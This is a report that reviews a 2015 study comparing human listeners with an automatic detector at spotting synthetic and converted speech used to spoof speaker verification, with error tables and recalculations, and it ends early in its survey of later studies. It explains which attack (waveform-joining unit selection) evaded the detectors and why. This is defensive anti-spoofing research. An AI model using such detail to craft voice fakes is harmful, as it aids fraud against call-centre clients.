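# Wester, Wu and Yamagishi on whether people or machines are better at detecting fake speech

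## Recognising a speaker and detecting a fake: the two abilities tested in 2015

Computers can imitate a particular person's voice well enough to fool both people and the software that call centres use to identify callers. In *Human vs Machine Spoofing Detection on Wideband and Narrowband Data* (2015), Wester, Wu and Yamagishi compared how well people and machines detect such imitations. They tested listeners and an automatic detector on human and artificial speech from the same database, using both clear recordings and recordings filtered to imitate a telephone line. The detector made far fewer errors than the listeners on most kinds of artificial speech, but it missed almost every sample of one kind that listeners usually caught.

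The study is part of research on automatic speaker verification, in which software accepts or rejects a claimed identity from a sample of the voice. For example, when a caller claims to be a certain client, the software compares the caller's voice with recordings the client made earlier. It can wrongly accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or reject the real client (a false rejection). In a spoofing attack, someone tries to cause a false acceptance by imitating the client's voice. An attacker could mimic the client or replay a recording, but the 2015 study dealt with two other methods: speech synthesis, which produces speech from text, and voice conversion, which alters one person's recorded speech to sound like another person. Wu, De Leon and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, explain that these two methods matter particularly for call centres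 because an attacker can't keep up a live conversation with a replayed recording, but can use free synthesis and conversion software to produce whatever words are needed.

The usual defence is a second piece of software, a detector, which classifies a sample as human or machine speech, whoever the speaker is. This task is called spoofing detection. A miss is spoofed speech that the detector (or a listener) classifies as human, and a false alarm is human speech classified as artificial. Some researchers use the two terms the other way round, because they treat human speech as the target. A detector gives each sample a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which a sample counts as human. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare systems without having to agree on a threshold, researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate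 at the threshold where the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal. The same measure works for speaker verification, where the two errors are false acceptances and false rejections.

The study arose from the first ASVspoof challenge, a competition between detectors held at the Interspeech conference in Dresden in September 2015. Before that, each research group had mostly tested its detector on its own data, against the same attack it had used for training. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), in *ASVspoof 2015*, argued that such results were almost impossible to compare and at best exaggerated how well the detectors worked. They also showed that a good verification system of the time had an equal error rate of 0.42% on clean human speech, but 45.79% under the most effective of ten attacks, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

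The organisers, including Wu and Yamagishi, gave every team the same recordings. The spoofed speech came from known attacks, which the teams could use to train their detectors, and unknown attacks, which appeared only in the final test. Sixteen teams submitted results. The challenge did not test human listeners. In a newsletter article that November, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) still listed a comparison with human performance as an idea for the future, although Wester and her co-authors had already presented one at the same conference as the challenge.

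### Earlier comparisons of listeners and machines

Earlier comparisons of people and machines had mostly tested speaker recognition. Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal, in *Human vs. Machine Speaker Identification with Telephone Speech*, used telephone conversations from a 1998 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. They played three-second clips to 65 listeners, who judged whether each clip came from a speaker they had just heard. When the target speaker used the same phone number in both recordings, panels of listeners and the best algorithm both had an equal error rate of 8%. When the number changed, both did worse, but the listeners' performance fell less.

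Listeners in the 1998 experiment performed about as well as the best machine only when their answers were combined. As individuals, they had a collective equal error rate of about 23% over all the calls. Averaging some 16 answers to each clip lowered it to 12%.

Automatic systems had improved by 2010. In *Approaching human listener accuracy with modern speaker verification*, Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2010) measured a 20% error rate for an automatic system and 22% for the combined answers of 36 listeners in Australia, Finland and Singapore. Wester and colleagues caution that none of those listeners were native speakers, and that non-native speakers do worse on many listening tasks. They also cite two studies of human mimics. One found that software made fewer errors than people on speakers who were deliberately changing their voices, and the other found that software and people judged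 imitations differently. They knew of no study that had tested listeners on synthetic or converted speech.

### Two questions and three tasks

Whether a voice belongs to a particular person and whether it is human at all are separate questions. They are easy to confuse when a fraudster uses a computer to imitate a client, because the voice must pass both tests for the fraudster to get in. A converted voice may sound entirely human but not much like the client. The simplest attack in the study, VC-C1, is close to this. It changes only the slope of the spectrum, roughly the balance between low and high frequencies. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *ASVspoof*, describe its output as having "high perceptual quality, but low speaker similarity". A synthetic voice can have the opposite problem, sounding very like the client but also audibly artificial.

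Wester and colleagues therefore gave every listener three tasks. In the first, all the speech was human. Listeners imagined that they controlled access to people's bank accounts. They heard five sentences from an account holder, then 21 pairs of recordings, each with a reference sample and a test sample, and answered "same" or "different" to each pair. On average about ten of the 21 test samples came from the account holder. The number varied, so that nobody could get the answers by counting. Each listener did this for three account holders. The instructions put equal weight on keeping impostors out and letting the right person in. (The design owes a good deal to Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal, who had also used 21 trials per speaker.)

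In the second task, listeners again had to judge the speaker's identity, but every test sample came from a synthesis or conversion system, and they knew this. The reference sample was still human. Listeners had to decide whether the artificial voice was based on the account holder or on somebody else, ignoring the poor sound quality as far as they could. There were 65 trials for each account holder, five for each of 13 attacks. In about 39 of them, the attack had used the account holder's voice as its model.

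Only the third task was spoofing detection. Listeners heard 130 samples, 65 human and 65 artificial (again five per attack), and labelled each one "human" or "machine". Beforehand they heard five examples of human speech and five of artificial speech, the artificial ones each from a different attack. The researchers added these after people did worse than expected in a pilot test, and told listeners that the examples did not cover every type of artificial speech in the test. In the role play, listeners now had to stop an impostor who was using speech technology to get into a bank account, with the instruction "You must not let this happen". That wording does not mention that rejecting a human caller is also a mistake, so it may have pushed people towards answering "machine".

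One hundred native English speakers did the three tasks with wideband speech and 30 with narrowband speech. To keep the groups comparable, Wester and colleagues used only the first 30 wideband listeners. Everyone sat in a sound-isolated booth with the same model of headphones, and a session took about an hour. These conditions are better for listening than those of somebody answering a phone at work.

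### The recordings, the attacks and the simulated telephone line

All the speech came from the SAS ("spoofing and anti-spoofing") database. Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2015, *SAS*) built it because earlier databases each covered one or two kinds of attack, which made it hard to settle even basic questions, such as whether conversion was more dangerous than synthesis. The human speech in SAS consists of newspaper sentences read by 106 speakers of British English in a studio that absorbs most echoes. The samples last only two or three seconds. The listening tests used speech from 46 speakers, 20 men and 26 women.

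The first version of SAS had nine attacks. The 2015 study used a larger set of 13, with five based on speech synthesis and eight on voice conversion. The database's creators made each spoofed sample from a sentence that an impostor had read. They gave the text to the synthesis systems and the recording to the conversion systems, so the human and artificial versions have the same words.

Four of the synthesis attacks use a statistical model that learns an average voice from hundreds of speakers. The model is then adapted to the target using either 24 sentences ("SMALL") or about 40 ("LARGE"), sampled at 16 or 48 kHz. The fifth, SS-MARY, uses unit selection, which joins short pieces of real recordings of the target. Most of the conversion attacks learn a mathematical mapping from one speaker's spectrum to another's. VC-FS instead picks short frames from the target's speech, and VC-C1 only adjusts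 the spectrum's slope.

In this study, "wideband" means speech sampled at 16 kHz (16,000 values a second), which can carry frequencies up to 8 kHz. For the narrowband version, the researchers halved the sampling rate to 8 kHz, which lowered the frequency limit to 4 kHz. They then used a simulation tool called FaNT to apply a filter with the frequency response specified for telephone equipment in the International Telecommunication Union's G.712 standard. This imitates the limited bandwidth of a phone line but adds no background noise, compression or dropouts. A real call would probably be harder for both listeners and detectors.

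### How well listeners recognised speakers

The telephone filter made listeners clearly worse at judging human voices. One of their two error rates rose from 6.26% in wideband to 13.33% in narrowband, and the other rose from 1.18% to 3.94%. Wester and colleagues found this unsurprising and compared it to the trouble people have telling siblings apart on the phone. The second rate rose more in proportion, but the 1.18% comes from only about a dozen wrong answers, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

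Wester and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels for the two errors. They give the 6.26% as false acceptances and the 1.18% as false rejections, which would mean that listeners were fairly lenient with impostors. But their table puts the 6.26% in a row for "Genuine" and the 1.18% in a row for "Impostor". If those words refer to the type of trial, the 6.26% must be the rate at which clients were turned away, and the 1.18% the rate at which impostors were let in. Their text also describes the rise to 3.94% as a rise in the misclassification of impostors.

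The 2016 journal article by Wu and colleagues, including Wester and Yamagishi, reports results for the same wideband task with more listeners. Its false acceptance rate is 2.39% and its false rejection rate is 9.38%, so here the larger rate is for the other error, false rejection. A calculation supports the same conclusion. Two listeners judged each speaker in the conference paper and five did in the journal article, and the two were probably among the five. If those two had accepted 6.26% of impostors, the overall rate would be about 2.5% even if the other three had accepted none, which is above the published 2.39%.

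This correction is an inference and does not come from the researchers. If it is right, listeners were strict, rejecting about 6% of genuine clients and accepting about 1% of impostors in wideband. Over the simulated phone line, they rejected about 13% of genuine clients and accepted about 4% of impostors.

Wu and colleagues also compared their larger group of listeners with verification software. A system given five sentences from each client wrongly accepted about 1.5% of human impostors, compared with 2.39% for the listeners. They concluded that the best automatic systems of the time were better than people at this task, at least on clean studio recordings.

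The pattern was different for artificial voices. In the second task, the acceptance rate is the percentage of artificial samples modelled on the account holder that listeners judged to be that person. A high rate means that the attack sounds much like the account holder. The average rate across the 13 attacks was 31.9% in wideband and 31.0% in narrowband.

| Attack | Method | Accepted, wideband (%) | Accepted, narrowband (%) |
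|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARY | Unit selection | 74.5 | 68.2 |
| SS-LARGE-16 | Adapted average voice, about 40 sentences | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| SS-LARGE-48 | Same, from 48 kHz recordings | 32.9 | 35.2 |
| SS-SMALL-16 | Adapted average voice, 24 sentences | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| SS-SMALL-48 | Same, from 48 kHz recordings | 28.7 | 34.8 |
| VC-FS | Selection of frames from the target's speech | 38.4 | 40.4 |
| VC-GMM | Statistical mapping of the spectrum | 32.9 | 27.8 |
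| VC-KPLS | Non-linear regression | 31.5 | 23.3 |
| VC-FEST | Statistical mapping, free Festvox toolkit | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| VC-LSP | Statistical mapping, different spectral features | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| VC-EVC | Mapping built from many Japanese speakers | 23.2 | 21.9 |
| VC-TVC | Same Japanese data, different model | 19.9 | 25.2 |
| VC-C1 | Change of spectral slope only | 6.9 | 10.0 |

Listeners accepted seven attacks less often in narrowband than in wideband, and six more often. Each percentage rests on fewer than 300 judgements, so a gap of a few points between narrowband and wideband could easily be chance. The differences between some attacks are much larger. In wideband, listeners accepted SS-MARY about three times in four, which makes sense for a voice assembled from the target's own recordings. They accepted VC-C1 about one time in 14, because it leaves most of the original speaker's voice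 in place. The larger group of listeners in 2016 gave similar results, at 76% and 7%.

Wester and colleagues slightly overstated the advantage of synthesis when they concluded that it gave a better likeness than conversion in almost all cases. In wideband, the five synthesis attacks average 41% and the eight conversion attacks 26%. But without SS-MARY the synthesis average drops to 33%, and the conversion attack VC-FS beats most of the remaining synthesis attacks.

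The verification software that Wu and colleagues tested also accepted SS-MARY most often and VC-C1 least often. Their most advanced system accepted SS-MARY in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the speakers' sex and the amount of speech it had from each client, and VC-C1 in 2% to 4%. Between those extremes, the system seems to have been much easier to fool than the listeners. It accepted SS-LARGE-16 in 86% to 98% of trials, while listeners in the same article accepted it in 39%. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, since people and software worked with different thresholds and trials. Still, the software was better than people at rejecting human impostors but accepted most of the artificial ones, so it needs a separate detector.

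## How often listeners and the detector were wrong

In a pilot test by Wester and colleagues, 20 listeners missed 31.6% of the artificial speech samples and mistook 10.6% of the human ones for artificial. The test used 130 human and 130 artificial wideband samples, with ten artificial samples from each of the 13 attacks. Listeners missed 15.5% of samples from the easiest attack to detect and 72% from the hardest. The researchers had expected listeners to soon make almost no mistakes, because people hear speech from birth and even in the womb.

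The researchers suspected that the clips did not sound the way people expect speech to sound. The samples lasted only two or three seconds and the recording conditions were unusual, so a listener might mistake artificial speech for a distorted human voice. For the main experiment, the researchers added the ten example clips, longer instructions and the bank role play. Wideband misses then fell to 8.43%, about a quarter of the pilot's rate, while false alarms rose slightly to 12.48%.

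Wester and colleagues concluded that the training had helped. It may well have, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of other changes. The detection test was half as long, which left less time for boredom. It also came last, after listeners had judged the identity of artificial voices. By then each person had heard roughly 195 samples that they knew to be artificial, from all 13 attacks, which is far more practice than five examples could give. Brief training also doesn't always work. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners were no better at telling human voices from AI clones after training than before.

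### Did listeners improve, or only become more suspicious?

Listeners answered "machine" for about 40% of samples in the pilot and 52% in the main wideband test. Someone who gave that answer every time would miss no fakes, so at least some of the fall in misses could have come from a greater readiness to call samples fake rather than from getting better at the task.

Psychologists deal with this problem by calculating sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It measures how well someone can separate two classes, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea behind it. Each sample gives the listener an impression of some strength, in this case of how artificial it sounds. The listener answers "machine" whenever the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. Human samples vary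 in how artificial they sound, and so do artificial ones, which gives two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. A listener who can't tell the classes apart has a d′ of 0. Moving the cut-off trades misses against false alarms but leaves d′ where it was. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of artificial samples that listeners call "machine", F is the proportion of human samples that they call "machine", and z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

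Wester and colleagues did not calculate d′, but it can be calculated from their pooled error rates. In the main wideband test, the hit rate (H) was 91.57% and the false-alarm rate (F) was 12.48%, so d′ is 1.38 − (−1.15), or about 2.5. The pilot's rates give about 1.7, and the narrowband rates (12.46% misses and 19.64% false alarms) give about 2.0. A listener who heard one human and one artificial sample and had to pick the artificial one would be right about 89% of the time with a d′ of 1.7, about 92% with 2.0, and about 96% with 2.5.

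Listeners in the main experiment therefore seem to have been better at telling real speech from fake, as well as more suspicious. If their sensitivity had stayed at 1.7 and only their cut-off had moved, reducing misses to 8.43% would have raised false alarms to about 36%.

The calculation also bears on the slight rise in false alarms. Wester and colleagues suggested that the instructions might have made listeners too cautious. Listeners did become more cautious than in the pilot, but in the pilot they had leaned noticeably towards "human". In the main wideband test they leaned only a little towards "machine". Completely neutral listeners with the same sensitivity would still have raised false alarms on about 10% of human samples, so over-caution accounts for only a small part of the 12.48%. (The rise from 10.6% is also small enough to be a chance difference between two groups of people.)

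Listeners leaned towards answering "machine" almost equally in narrowband and wideband, but their sensitivity was lower in narrowband. The telephone filter apparently made real and artificial speech harder to tell apart, rather than just making everything sound fake. Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, relied on this result to predict that poor connections would make listeners worse at identifying both kinds of speech.

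These values of d′ are rough. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that neither assumption can be tested with yes-or-no answers. They also advise against pooling people who differ much in sensitivity or leaning, but the 2015 paper gives only pooled rates. A mixture of 13 very different attacks is unlikely to fit a single bell curve.

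### The detector's results

The detector combined two simpler ones. One used the strength of the frequencies in the speech, and the other used their phase, roughly how the sound waves line up in time. The researchers picked these features because they are easy to extract without much tuning. In the abstract, Wester and colleagues write that the automatic algorithms "outperformed human listeners across the board".

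The table gives error rates overall and for the four attacks that matter most for checking this. The last row is an average calculated from the published rates for the other 12 attacks.

| Error rate (%) | Listeners, wideband | Detector, wideband | Listeners, narrowband | Detector, narrowband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on human speech | 12.48 | 0.30 | 19.64 | 1.03 |
| Misses, all 13 attacks | 8.43 | 7.82 | 12.46 | 6.08 |
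| Misses, SS-MARY | 8.15 | 98.08 | 6.00 | 48.14 |
| Misses, VC-C1 | 27.41 | 1.18 | 40.67 | 4.76 |
| Misses, VC-GMM | 17.04 | 1.36 | 20.00 | 13.16 |
| Misses, VC-FEST | 5.19 | 0.73 | 10.67 | 12.59 |
| Misses, all except SS-MARY | 8.46 | 0.30 | 13.00 | 2.57 |

The detector made far fewer errors than listeners on human speech. In wideband, it mistook about one human sample in 330 for fake, while listeners mistook one in eight. It also missed fewer fake samples than listeners for 12 of the 13 wideband attacks. The exception was SS-MARY, where the detector missed 98.08% of samples and listeners missed 8.15%. The claim that the detector did better "across the board" is therefore wrong, and Wester and colleagues make an exception for SS-MARY in the body of the paper.

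Wester, Wu and Yamagishi don't mention a second exception, in narrowband, where the detector missed 12.59% of VC-FEST samples and listeners missed 10.67%. This difference is probably due to chance. Listeners made 16 misses in 150 judgements, and three more would have reversed the order. Sampling error alone gives their miss rate a range of roughly 7% to 17%.

The averages hide most of this. Anyone who looked only at the overall wideband miss rates, 8.43% and 7.82%, would think that people and the detector were about equally good at catching fakes. In fact SS-MARY supplies more than 96% of the detector's average. Without that attack, the detector's mean miss rate is 0.30% and the listeners' is about 8.5%. Listeners had a weak spot too, since VC-C1 accounts for a quarter of their misses at both bandwidths, but their errors were spread much more evenly. (An average over 13 attacks also describes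 the danger properly only if attackers use all 13 equally often, which seems unlikely once they know which one works.)

With the telephone filter, the detector's overall miss rate fell from 7.82% in wideband to 6.08% in narrowband, but only because its misses on SS-MARY fell by half. Its mean miss rate on the other 12 attacks rose from 0.30% to 2.57%, almost entirely because of VC-GMM, VC-FEST and VC-C1. Listeners averaged 13.0% on the same 12 attacks in narrowband, so the detector still missed far fewer overall, but it was no longer clearly ahead on VC-GMM.

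### Different thresholds

Comparing miss rates alone is a little unfair to the detector, because it raised so few false alarms. Its operators could have moved the threshold to catch more fakes. The detector would then have rejected more human speech, but its false alarm rate could have risen a lot before it matched the listeners' rates.

Calculating d′ for single attacks gives a rough correction. For VC-FEST in narrowband, d′ is about 3.5 for the detector and 2.1 for listeners, so the detector was probably better at recognising this attack even though it missed slightly more of the samples. For SS-MARY in wideband, listeners still have a clearly higher d′, 2.5 against 0.7. In narrowband, both are at about 2.4, so with a threshold that allowed as many false alarms as the listeners raised, the detector might have caught about as many SS-MARY samples as they did. This is a guess, because it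 depends on the tails of the bell curves, where the assumption of normality is least reliable.

The conference paper does not explain how the researchers set the threshold. In their 2016 article, Wu and colleagues set it at the equal error rate on separate development recordings. The 2015 study may have used the same method, but we can't tell from its published rates. A curve of misses against false alarms for the detector on each attack would have made the comparison much easier to interpret.

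### How much weight the numbers can bear

The listeners' percentages for individual attacks are based on few judgements, because each person heard only five samples per attack. Thirty listeners would give 150 judgements per attack, and the narrowband percentages are consistent with that number. The wideband percentages are consistent with 135, which suggests that they include only 27 of the 30 people. The detector must have judged far more samples, because some of its miss rates are as low as 0.01%.

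One pair of results shows why small differences between attacks should be given little weight. SS-SMALL-16 and SS-SMALL-48 are the same synthesis system, adapted with recordings at different sampling rates. In wideband, listeners missed 8.89% of the first and 2.96% of the second. In narrowband, they missed 2.67% of the first and 14.00% of the second. It's hard to see why a telephone filter would make one easier to catch and the other much harder, especially as it removes the high frequencies that the 48 kHz recordings add. Particular speakers, clips or listeners may be responsible. Wester and colleagues report no significance tests and no figures for how much listeners differed. This also makes the bandwidths harder to compare, because different people did the wideband and narrowband tests.

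The big differences are more reliable, because chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 8.15% and 98.08% on SS-MARY, or between 27.41% and 1.18% on VC-C1.

It's less clear how well the error rates would apply to real calls. Half the samples were fake, and listeners knew that fakes were present, although the paper does not mention whether they knew the proportion. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, write that their own experiment had the same weakness, since fakes are much rarer in ordinary life and people told to expect them probably listen more attentively. An unsuspecting person might well miss more than 8% of the attacks in the 2015 study. But that person would have context that the listeners lacked, such as knowing the caller or noticing an odd request, and would usually hear more than one short sentence.

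The clean recordings may also have made the detector look more accurate than it would be in practice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left out noise and transmission effects, and that practical detectors would have to handle both. The telephone filter in the 2015 study reproduces only some of these effects, yet it raised the detector's miss rate on VC-GMM from 1.36% to 13.16%.

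The machine results come from one detector, built from features chosen for convenience, in a year when 16 teams entered the ASVspoof challenge. Its failure on SS-MARY shows that a detector with excellent results on 12 attacks can fail almost completely on a thirteenth, but other detectors of the time might not have failed on that attack.

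## Why people and machines missed different fakes, and what that means for relying on people

The detector measured traces left by rebuilding speech from a mathematical description. SS-MARY joins pieces of real recordings, so it left few of these traces, but listeners could probably hear the joins. VC-C1 rebuilds the speech, so it left traces the detector could measure, but it often sounded human because it keeps a real person's rhythm and intonation.

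### How the detector worked

The detector analyses very short stretches of sound. Wu and colleagues describe the steps in their 2016 journal article, which tests both halves of this detector along with several others. Software cuts a sample into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 5 milliseconds, so a two-second sentence gives about 400 frames. A Fourier transform then splits each frame into simple waves. For each frequency ω, the result is

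X(ω) = |X(ω)| e^(jφ(ω))

where |X(ω)| is the magnitude (the strength of the wave) and φ(ω) is the phase (the point in its cycle at which the wave starts).

One half of the detector uses only the magnitudes. It adds up the energy in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes logarithms and summarises the resulting curve in 18 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). These describe the overall shape of the spectrum and leave out most of the detail about pitch.

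The other half uses only the phases. These are angles, which jump whenever they pass a full turn, so the software first removes the jumps. It then takes the cosine of each angle, which keeps every value between −1 and 1, and again summarises the curve in 18 numbers. For both halves, the software also records how fast each number is changing and how fast that rate is changing, which makes 54 numbers per frame in each half.

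Each half has one statistical model of human speech and one of artificial speech. These are Gaussian mixture models, which add together many bell curves (1,024 in the 2015 study) to describe which combinations of the 54 numbers are common. The score for a sample C is

Λ(C) = log p(C | human model) − log p(C | artificial model)

so a higher score means that the sample fits the human model better. The last step, called fusion, adds the scores from the two halves in a weighted sum.

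### Why VC-C1 fooled listeners more than the detector

Phase is useful for detecting fake speech because a lot of speech software discards it. In a typical voice conversion system, a program called a vocoder reduces a recording to a few parameters, such as the pitch and the outline of the spectrum. The system changes some of these, and the vocoder builds new sound from the result. Wu, Chng and Li (2012), in *Detecting Converted Speech and Natural Speech for anti-Spoofing Attack in Speaker Recognition*, point out that this process loses the original phase, whichever parameters the system changes.

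They tested this by putting ordinary telephone speech through a vocoder without converting it, and training a detector on the output. Although the detector had no converted speech to learn from, its equal error rate on converted speech was only 5.95% with cosine phase features, compared with 20.20% with MFCCs.

VC-C1 also uses a vocoder, which rebuilds every frame even though the system changes little except the slope of the spectrum. The timing and intonation still come from a person reading aloud. Wester and colleagues think VC-C1 fooled listeners most because this preserves naturalness.

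The 2016 results for separate detectors support this explanation. The phase detector missed only 0.44% of VC-C1 samples, while the MFCC detector missed 27.08%, about the same share as listeners missed in 2015. Both detectors had been trained on examples of VC-C1, so 27% is a poor result. On VC-FEST, the phase detector missed 21.89% and the MFCC detector only 0.84%, so it helps to use both.

### Why SS-MARY fooled the detector more than listeners

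SS-MARY cuts recordings of the target speaker into diphones, which run from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next, and joins their waveforms without using a vocoder. Wu and colleagues argue that this keeps the phase natural except perhaps at the joins, so phase-based detectors are a bad way to catch this attack.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the MFCC detector doesn't use phase at all and still missed 89.30% of SS-MARY samples, nearly as many as the phase detector (92.76%). More likely, most frames of SS-MARY are real speech, in magnitude as well as phase. The frames that span a join may be odd, but they are a minority, and a model that scores frames almost one at a time has little information about whether each follows naturally from the last.

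VC-FS makes a useful comparison. It also picks pieces of the target's real speech, but a vocoder then rebuilds the sound, and the 2015 detector missed none of the wideband samples. So it isn't enough for an attack to start from real speech. The real waveform has to survive. (VC-FS was one of the attacks used for training in 2016, and probably in 2015 too, which weakens the comparison a little.)

Listeners can notice things that the detector mostly ignored. SS-MARY's rhythm and melody come from software, and the joins between pieces of recorded speech may be audible. Syrdal and Conkie (2005), in *Perceptually-based data-driven join costs*, say that unit selection in general keeps much of the naturalness of the original speech but can leave audible breaks.

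In *Pitch Contours as Predictors of Audible Concatenation Artifacts*, Legát and Matoušek (2011) cut recorded Czech sentences in the middle of a vowel, joined halves from different recordings, and asked listeners whether they could hear the join. They then trained a classifier to predict the listeners' answers from the pitch just before and after each join. For sentences on which at least 80% of listeners agreed, the best version matched their answer more than 90% of the time.

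Their joins had no smoothing, so they were probably rougher than those in SS-MARY. Wester and colleagues also didn't ask their listeners what made SS-MARY sound fake. Audible joins are a likely explanation, but the 2015 experiment didn't test this.

### The 2016 study

In Wu and colleagues' wideband detection results, 84 listeners mistook 11.94% of human samples for fakes and missed 8.10% of SS-MARY and 23.81% of VC-C1 samples. These figures are close to those of 2015, but they seem to come from the same experiment with more of its 100 listeners included, so they aren't an independent replication. They are less noisy than the 2015 figures, with 420 judgements per attack.

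The article also tests a larger detector that fuses six simpler ones. It missed less than 1% of the fakes from every attack except SS-MARY, where it missed 97.76%, a higher share than any of its six components missed alone.

One component, a pitch-pattern detector, missed only 1.96% of SS-MARY samples. It turns the pitch of a whole sample into a black-and-white image and measures features such as how steady the pitch is. Fusion gave it a weight of 0.97, compared with 26.71 for MFCCs. The researchers had learned the weights on five known attacks, none of which joined waveforms. Three of the five were voice conversion systems, which mostly copy the pitch movements of a real speaker. The detector missed 68.73% of VC-C1 samples and 60.56% of VC-FEST samples, so the evidence available during training justified its low weight.

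The 1.96% is also less impressive than it looks. The pitch-pattern detector missed 27.39% of known attacks in the final test. Because its threshold was set at the equal error rate on development recordings of those attacks, it probably rejected about a quarter of human speech too. If so, its d′ for SS-MARY would be about 2.7, barely above the listeners' 2.6.

### The argument for using both

In 2015, Wester and colleagues concluded only that people and machines detect spoofing differently. The 2016 article goes further. Its argument is roughly:

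1. Automatic systems usually outperform ordinary listeners.
2. Listeners are still better at catching speech made of joined waveforms.
3. So the practical approach for now, for example in call centres, is to combine the decisions of both.

The first premise is true of these recordings, but it depends on the choice of attacks. Eleven of the 13 attacks use the same vocoder, STRAIGHT, including four of the five known attacks and every unknown attack except SS-MARY. A detector that had learned to recognise STRAIGHT would therefore do well on most of the "unknown" attacks without being good at detecting new kinds of fake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the database leans towards this vocoder. They also limit their claim to ordinary listeners, and suggest testing forensic speech scientists and people with an exceptional memory for voices.

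The second premise rests on a single unit-selection system, SS-MARY, but more than one detector had trouble with it. In their review of the ASVspoof challenge, Wu and colleagues list 16 teams' equal error rates on SS-MARY. Fifteen teams had rates between about 20% and 46%. The best team had 8.49%, which is about as good as the listeners, so a machine could match people on this attack even in 2015.

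SS-MARY also matters more than the other 12 attacks because it imitated the target's voice most closely. Adding the six-part detector to verification software cut acceptance of every other attack to below 1%, but the software still accepted SS-MARY in 85% to 98% of trials.

For SS-MARY, a better-trained machine could close the gap without help from people. If the known attacks had included one that joined waveforms, fusion would probably have given the pitch-pattern detector more weight. Wu and colleagues also reason in the review that, since people can hear the difference, there must be some acoustic feature that a machine could use. Todisco, Delgado and Evans (2016) introduced such a feature in *A new feature for automatic speaker verification anti-spoofing*, reducing the error on this attack to about 1%.

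It's less clear that better training would deal with the next unfamiliar attack. In *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) found that the new feature did much worse than an older one on several other attacks, and that the best evidence of a more recent waveform-joining attack lay above 7.6 kHz, which an ordinary telephone line would remove. So there is still some reason to want a second, different kind of check. But the 2015 listeners happened to be good at the one attack where it mattered, and people may not catch what the machine misses next time.

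### What a combined check would cost

Neither paper estimates what its error rates would mean for a call centre, so this report adds the two calculations below, using the 2015 rates.

Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and its staff and detector do as well as the listeners and detector did over the simulated telephone line.

| Out of 10,000 calls | Listeners | Detector |
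|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, if all 13 attacks are equally common | 88 | 94 |
| Fakes caught, if all are SS-MARY | 94 | 52 |
| Fakes caught, if all are VC-C1 | 59 | 95 |
| Real callers wrongly flagged | 1,944 | 102 |

Against a mixture of attacks, listeners and the detector catch similar numbers of fakes, but listeners wrongly flag about 19 times as many real callers. Only about one in 23 of the callers they flag would be fake, compared with almost half of those the detector flags. Staff who are wrong that often would probably stop acting on their suspicions.

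The second calculation combines the listener's and the detector's decisions. Wu and colleagues don't specify a rule for this, and the choice matters a lot. If the call centre acts only when both judge a call to be fake, about 98% of SS-MARY calls still get through in wideband. To catch them, it would have to let the listener overrule the detector.

If the call centre instead flags a call when either the listener or the machine classifies it as fake, and their errors are independent, wideband misses on SS-MARY fall from 98.08% for the machine alone to 0.9808 × 0.0815, or about 8%. False alarms rise from 0.30% to 1 − (0.8752 × 0.9970), or about 12.7%, nearly all of them from the listeners. The independence assumption hardly matters, because however much the errors overlap, misses on SS-MARY would stay between 6.2% and 8.2%, and false alarms between 12.5% and 12.8%.

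Whether it is worth adding the listeners depends on how many attackers use something like SS-MARY. With 100 fakes in 10,000 wideband calls, adding the listeners would wrongly flag about 1,230 more real callers. If every fake is SS-MARY, it would also catch about 90 more fakes, with some 14 real callers wrongly flagged for each. If all 13 attacks are equally common, it would catch only about seven more, with about 170 real callers wrongly flagged for each. These false alarms are easier to accept if a flag only leads to an extra security question or a call back to the client's usual number.

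The call centre could also accept more false alarms from the detector and leave the listeners out. In wideband this wouldn't be enough, because by the rough d′ method a detector with 12.7% false alarms would still miss about two-thirds of SS-MARY samples. Over the telephone line, listeners and the detector had about the same d′ for SS-MARY, so accepting more false alarms might help as much as adding listeners. The case for listeners is therefore weakest on telephone lines, which a call centre is most likely to use.

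These calculations probably also overestimate how well people would do, since the 2015 listeners sat in quiet booths and expected fakes. Call-centre staff must handle the caller's request while they listen, and someone who gets an unexpected call in a relative's voice may not consider that it could be fake. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) found that untrained listeners in a more lifelike setting were generally unable to detect synthetic speech. Wu and colleagues proposed using people to supplement a detector, and their results give little support to relying on staff or relatives alone.

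## What later studies found as synthetic speech improved

Listeners in the 2015 study heard fakes made before neural networks began generating the sound wave itself, around 2017. Researchers have since tested people on newer fakes, and sometimes compared the listeners with newer detectors. Each study used different attacks, listeners and scoring, so lower accuracy in a later study doesn't by itself show that people have got worse at detecting fakes or that the fakes have got better.

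### Can listeners still tell?

The closest successor to the 2015 listening test used fakes from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASV spoof 2019*, asked 1,145 people online to imagine they worked in a bank's call centre. The listeners scored clips from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly human). Unlike in 2015, the instructions included a warning that calling nearly everything artificial would bring complaints from real customers. Each of the 13 attacks received about 1,200 scores, and real speech from the target speakers received about 27,000.

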